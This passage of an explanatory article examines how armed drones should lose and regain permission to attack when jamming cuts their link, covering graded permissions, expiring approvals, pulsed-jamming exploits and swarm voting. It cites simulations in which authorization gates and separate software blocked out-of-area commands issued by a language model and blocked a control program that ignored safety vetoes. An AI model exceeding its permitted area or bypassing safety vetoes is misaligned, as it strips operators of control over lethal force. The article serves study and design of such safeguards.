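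The extra two years give the experts time to say what should happen when a link fails. They could replace "and/or" with "and", or add a deadline that starts when the operator loses contact. Militaries would predictably object, since enemies would learn from a published deadline how long they had to keep jamming. If both sides in a war obeyed the same rule, each would lose some attacks to the other's jammers, but the side that relied more on drones would lose more.

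Checking compliance would be difficult too. An inspector can measure a missile's length, but a drone's default may be one line of software that its owner can change overnight. In peacetime, governments would have to rely largely on each other's word. In a war, soldiers could see what jammed drones did, but they might not be able to tell whether a drone that crashed into a house after losing its link had targeted the house, missed something else, or fallen there.

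## Can a jammed weapon lose some permissions without becoming useless?

Under graded permissions, a weapon that loses its link or sensors may still take some actions, such as tracking a target, but not others, such as diving on it. This gives designers an option between a drone that goes home when jammed and one that attacks whatever it finds. Oktenli's reply to the sanctuary objection is based on this approach.

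### Scouting without a link

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Matthew Corbett proposes applying "commander's intent" to jammed reconnaissance drones. Armies use it to prepare soldiers to lose contact with headquarters. It states the result an operation should achieve and the key tasks that lead to it, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. Corbett suggests that crews load such tasks into a drone before launch, so that it can fall back on them when it loses contact with its operator.

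In his fictional example, a ground unit has to find and destroy certain enemy systems, which it has ranked by importance. It launches small drones with cameras and possibly weapons, and jamming soon cuts them off. Each drone then flies in sequence to areas where planners expect targets, while recognition software compares the camera's picture with the list. When the software finds a match, the drone calculates the target's map coordinates from its own estimated position. If GPS is jammed too, the drone navigates by motion sensors and by mapping its surroundings. It then flies back to where it lost the link, and on towards its operator until the link returns and it can report. The operator can send it out again with the same tasks or new ones.

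This drone doesn't have to attack anything by itself. Corbett accepts that its report will probably lead other units to use lethal force, but people can make that decision. This delays the strike, however. If the drone finds a launcher 8 km inside the jammed area and flies out at 60 km/h, it needs eight minutes to leave. If the artillery needs another four minutes, a launcher that drove off at 40 km/h as soon as the drone turned back could be 8 km away by then.

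The earlier model can put a rough value on the delay. Its jammed drone had a 0.3 chance of hitting the target. Suppose this combines a 0.5 chance of finding the target with a 0.6 chance of then hitting it, and that artillery also hits 60% of the targets that are still where the drone reported them. If p is the chance that a target hasn't moved, a drone that reports is worth 30p + 2, and a drone that attacks is worth 30 − 0.1W. Attacking is better only if

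W < 280 − 300p

If half the targets stay put, the limit on W falls from 280 to 130. If more than about 93% stay put, reporting is better even when wrong strikes do the attacker no harm. These figures leave out the price of the shells and the artillery's own mistakes. Corbett's design therefore suits supply depots and dug-in guns, but is much less useful against launchers that fire and leave.

Corbett writes that the necessary techniques exist but that no single military drone combines them. The nearest flight trials were part of CODE, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones working together in Arizona without GPS or communications. They searched for planned and unexpected targets and carried out mock attacks on them. DARPA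 (2019) describes a final demonstration with six real aircraft and virtual targets, and states that before CODE, a drone that lost contact would revert to its last programmed mission. DARPA called the tests successful but published no hit or error rates with these announcements. The CODE aircraft also attacked without live human direction, so the trials provide little evidence about a drone that only reports.

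### Quick to restrict, slow to restore

A drone that loses permission to attack also needs a rule for getting it back. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli considers a munition that has correctly held back from attacking because its link, navigation and sensors have all deteriorated. Then just one of these improves, for example when the link briefly returns or the munition gets a clean position fix. If a single good reading restores full permission, the munition may switch back and forth between attacking and holding fire, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

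Thermostats avoid a similar problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Oktenli's version is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon loses a permission as soon as an essential condition fails. It regains the permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed that evidence, or an operator has given fresh input. Designers could also require a combination. He sets no universal waiting time, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition that loiters near civilians.

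Oktenli also wants designers to list in advance the conditions for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking, and to tie every restored permission to the evidence behind it. If the target track or the position fix changed before the weapon fired, the permission would lapse. A drone that had regained permission to attack one lorry could not then attack a similar one that came out of the smoke.

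Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a comparable rule for software agents. Each agent had a readiness score and one of six levels of authority. If the score dropped by more than 0.10 in one step, the rule cut the agent's authority at once, while each increase in authority took three good readings in a row. When conditions worsened suddenly, the rule restricted agents in the same step, two steps sooner than a rule that waited for three readings in both directions. But when the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, the rule hardly ever triggered. On average, the agents then held more authority than their scores justified for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps.

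If a rule measures how fast the evidence gets worse instead of how bad it is, an enemy could exploit it by increasing interference gradually, much as a spoofer slowly shifts a false GPS signal. Designers can avoid this in Oktenli's rule by setting a fixed minimum for each condition.

### Jamming in pulses

Suppose an enemy jams a loitering munition's control link for 28 seconds, leaves it clear for 2, and repeats. If one good reading of the link restores permission to attack, the munition can begin a dive only during those 2 seconds, and the enemy chooses when they occur. The enemy can leave the link clear while the munition is over a field of dummy tanks, or over a street where a strike would embarrass the attacker, and jam it again when a real launcher drives past.

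At 100 km/h, the munition covers only about 56 metres during a two-second break in the jamming, so it could rarely finish an attack if it lost permission to attack again when the jamming resumed. The danger is greatest if its designers let it complete any dive it has begun.

If the munition needs 20 clear seconds before it regains permission, the enemy can't choose its moment to fire this way. But the pulses now keep the munition restricted indefinitely, which gives the enemy back part of its sanctuary. With a longer wait, the enemy can maintain that sanctuary with less jamming, because it needs to interrupt the link only once before each wait ends. The table assumes that a one-second burst is enough to restart the wait.

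| Clear time required | Result with 2 clear seconds in every 30 | Share of the time the enemy must jam to keep the munition restricted |
|---|---|---|
| One good reading | Can begin an attack in gaps the enemy chooses | All of it |
| 5 seconds | Cannot attack | About 17% |
| 20 seconds | Cannot attack | About 5% |

Changing the length of the waiting time can't remove both problems, because a short wait gives the enemy more influence over when the weapon can fire, and a long one makes it easier to stop the weapon from firing at all.

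A jammed weapon can sometimes still get fresh input from its operator. A two-second gap in the jamming may be enough to send a still picture and coordinates. The operator could study the picture while the enemy jams, then approve or reject the target in the next gap. The picture would be about 30 seconds old by then, and a car at 50 km/h could have driven 400 metres, but a parked launcher would probably still be there. The enemy could prevent this by jamming continuously, but that would use more power and expose the jammer more.

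### Approvals that expire

An operator's approval can also outlast the link for a short, fixed time. If the approval lasts 15 seconds after the last contact, a drone flying at 100 km/h can travel about 420 metres before the approval expires. That is enough to finish a lock-on attack from 300 metres, but not to spend half an hour searching. A stronger jammer that breaks the link a kilometre from the target would still stop the attack, because the drone would need 36 seconds to get there. The army could extend the approval to 40 seconds, but this would also allow more time for civilians to arrive or soldiers to surrender when the operator can no longer call off the attack.

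Permission to attack can also be limited by distance. Approval to attack a parked lorry might lapse if the object in the drone's sights is more than 50 metres from where the operator marked the lorry. This would stop the drone from switching to another lorry farther down the road, but it could still switch to one parked alongside.

The closest published test of expiring approvals is a simulation in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026). Two quadcopters and a ground vehicle, all running the PX4 autopilot software, defended a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. Before a quadcopter could intercept the drone, radar and a radio detector had to agree within three seconds, a camera had to confirm the object, and software standing in for a human supervisor had to approve a response to that target. The threat confirmation expired after 10 seconds and the approval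 after 15.

The system launched an interception in all 20 runs at each delay when the approval came 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmation, but in none of the 20 runs when it came after 20 seconds. The intruder crossed the camera's view in about 8.5 seconds, so the last confirmation expired roughly 18.5 seconds after the first, and a later approval could not renew it. The expiry time therefore also limits how long a person can take to decide. The system launched no interceptions in 60 further runs with conflicting sensors, late camera evidence or a refusal from the supervisor.

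In an early version of the simulation, a single approval allowed several missions until it expired, and both quadcopters chased the same intruder and collided. With armed drones, one approval could allow several attacks, so it should also limit their number.

Expiry also depends on a trustworthy clock. When the researchers held a vehicle's safety clock at zero, its safety software treated every sensor reading as out of date and grounded a healthy vehicle in all ten runs. A stopped clock can therefore create the same sanctuary problem as jamming. In a separate test, they froze the clock at a plausible time, and the software failed to detect that the sensors had stopped. They recommend an independent timer that attackers can't tamper with. Spoofing could also corrupt the clock of a drone that gets its time from satellite navigation.

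The program that checks approvals has to be separate from the one that flies the drone. Oktenli argued for this in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, adding that a weapon should pause before an irreversible action and abort if approval doesn't arrive in time. In a simulation, Borghoff and colleagues replaced a quadcopter's control program with one that ignored safety vetoes. The quadcopter hit a building in all ten runs when this program was responsible for enforcing the vetoes, and in none of ten when a separate gate blocked its commands. However, the simulation covered interception without weapons, and they say real networks and contested links still need testing on hardware.

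### Approved areas and types of target

Commanders can also approve an attack area before launch and bar the drone from attacking outside it. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested a related limit on drones that took orders from language models. In 62 trials, the model issued a command that would have sent the aircraft outside its permitted area, and separate software blocked the command every time. The trials did not include jamming, so they show only that the limit works when the drone knows its location.

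Jamming satellite navigation shrinks the usable part of an approved area. Suppose the area is 2 km square and the drone's position could be wrong by 300 metres in any direction. To be sure of staying inside, the drone has to keep 300 metres from every edge, which leaves a 1.4 km square, about half the original area. If the error grows to a kilometre, nothing is left. If the drone's software didn't account for the error, the drone could attack outside the area while the software recorded that it was inside.

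The US Air Force tested approved behaviours, which it called "plays", on real bombs. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), an F-16 released two bombs in December 2020 that had radios and rules of engagement preloaded by a mission planner. The bombs detected a GPS jammer, determined under those rules that it wasn't the most important target, and together identified two others. But a software loading error kept the new target locations from reaching their navigation systems, so the bombs hit a fail-safe location instead. The test showed that weapons can follow such rules in flight, but also that a software error can prevent a correct decision from being carried out.

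Oktenli suggests that a jammed weapon might still attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, but would need fresh confirmation from outside to attack others. In his June article, he also proposes requiring a person to approve strikes near protected civilian infrastructure. The following rules are an invented example of how an army could combine these ideas.

| Target | What the drone may do after losing its link |
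|---|---|
| A military radar in an approved area | Attack if its radio signal and the camera picture agree |
| A tank the pilot has already marked | Finish the attack within 15 seconds |
| A lorry nobody has marked | Track it and report when the link returns |
| Any target near a hospital | Hold fire until an operator approves |
| People | Hold fire |

Under these rules, jamming would protect lorries but not working radars. The enemy would adapt, perhaps by switching its radars off or moving them next to hospitals. But a radar that is switched off is less useful to its owner, so the weapon would have had some effect without firing.

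### Self-deactivation

Self-deactivation can also happen in stages. A drone that disarmed its warhead after a few minutes without contact could keep scouting and would be safer to bring home. If the disarming were permanent, the enemy could stop the drone from attacking again by jamming it for those few minutes. If the drone could rearm itself, it would need a recovery rule like Oktenli's, which would have the same weakness to pulsed jamming.

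Some weapons can't hover or return. A falling bomb has to land somewhere, so the crew has to choose a safe place before releasing it, as the Air Force did in its test. But in combat, a field that was empty when the crew chose it could have refugees in it by the time the bomb arrives.

### Relaying orders and voting in a swarm

According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a central concern with armed swarms is what individual drones do after losing the swarm or its leader. One way to keep them under control is to have some members relay a commander's orders. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review, finds that using high-flying, long-endurance aircraft as relays makes a swarm's communications more robust, but losing a relay can split the swarm.

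Jamming that cuts some drones off from their commander is most dangerous if the drones keep attacking until they receive an order to stop, because that order may never reach them. In a safer design, permission to attack expires unless the commander renews it with a regular message, which relays pass on. Drones that stop receiving the message hold their fire, which gives the enemy a reason to shoot down the relays.

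The Air Force bombs demonstrated part of this in their final test in May 2021. AFRL (2021) reported that six of them formed a network with a ground station, which sent an order to attack a new high-priority target. The announcement doesn't mention any attempt to jam the order.

The drones could also vote, which Scharre describes in War on the Rocks' *Commanding the Swarm* as one way for a swarm to coordinate when its members can exchange only a little data. He suggests that a person could approve high-risk actions, such as the use of force, while the swarm handles the rest.

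Suppose five drones look at a lorry and may attack only if at least three classify it as military. Suppose also that their errors are independent. If each recognises a real military lorry 90% of the time, the group will approve an attack on one 99% of the time. If each mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one 2% of the time, the group will do so about once in 13,000 cases. But if all five share a flaw that makes them misclassify the same lorries, voting will not correct the errors, and the group will still misclassify 2% of civilian lorries.

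Jamming can stop a swarm of five drones from getting the three votes it needs to attack. If jamming isolates two drones, the other three must all agree, and the chance that they approve an attack on a real target falls to 73%. If it isolates a third, the swarm can't attack. If the rule instead required only a majority of the drones still in contact, an isolated drone could approve its own attack, and the enemy could turn the swarm into five unsupervised weapons by separating its members. Always requiring three votes prevents this but gives the enemy more sanctuary.

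Links within a swarm are harder to jam than the link to a distant operator. If two drones are 50 metres apart and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres away, each receives the other's signal 100 times as strongly as the jamming. This advantage is gone by the time the drones are 50 metres from the jammer, so they should vote before the final dive.

A vote also has to withstand false reports. The robots in *Swarm Oracle* (2025) rejected all incorrect reports as long as fewer than a third of the robots were hostile, but they took longer to agree as the number of hostile robots rose. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) describes swarms whose members reject suspicious commands and decide among themselves instead. This protects them from an enemy who has taken over the command channel, but they might also reject a genuine order to abandon an attack halfway through. An armed swarm should therefore obey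 any authenticated order to stop, even if it refuses other orders.

### What the Pentagon asks testers to check

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the US armed forces should test AI-enabled and autonomous systems before and after fielding them. Testers must combine real systems with simulations to explore "failure states" and see how well a weapon works under "degraded states". Tests may include cognitive electronic attack, in which the jammer adapts to what it meets. Test organisations must also support monitoring of weapons in service, for instance through systems that automatically disengage them or return them to safer modes.

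These procedures give testers good reason to jam a graded-permission drone, but they don't mention lost links or when a withdrawn permission should return. A drone could pass a test by stopping its attack under jamming, even if one second without jamming would have let it start again. Oktenli wants testers to plot a weapon's permissions throughout an attack and to try pulsed interference. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for it mature, so it may not cover some swarm software that learns to cope with jamming.

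No armed force or manufacturer appears to have published results for an armed drone that loses and regains permissions under jamming. Oktenli has tested his own permission system in simulations of a small ground rover. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, his research proposal to DARPA, reports that the rover took unsafe actions 3.4% of the time over 350 runs, compared with 42.3% under a simple on-off threshold. An unsafe action means moving or turning faster than the rover's current permissions allow, so the figures don't measure attacks on wrong targets. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), the public record of the simulations, defers hardware results to a later version. In the DARPA proposal, Oktenli plans 75 runs with a physical rover, including some with disrupted communications.
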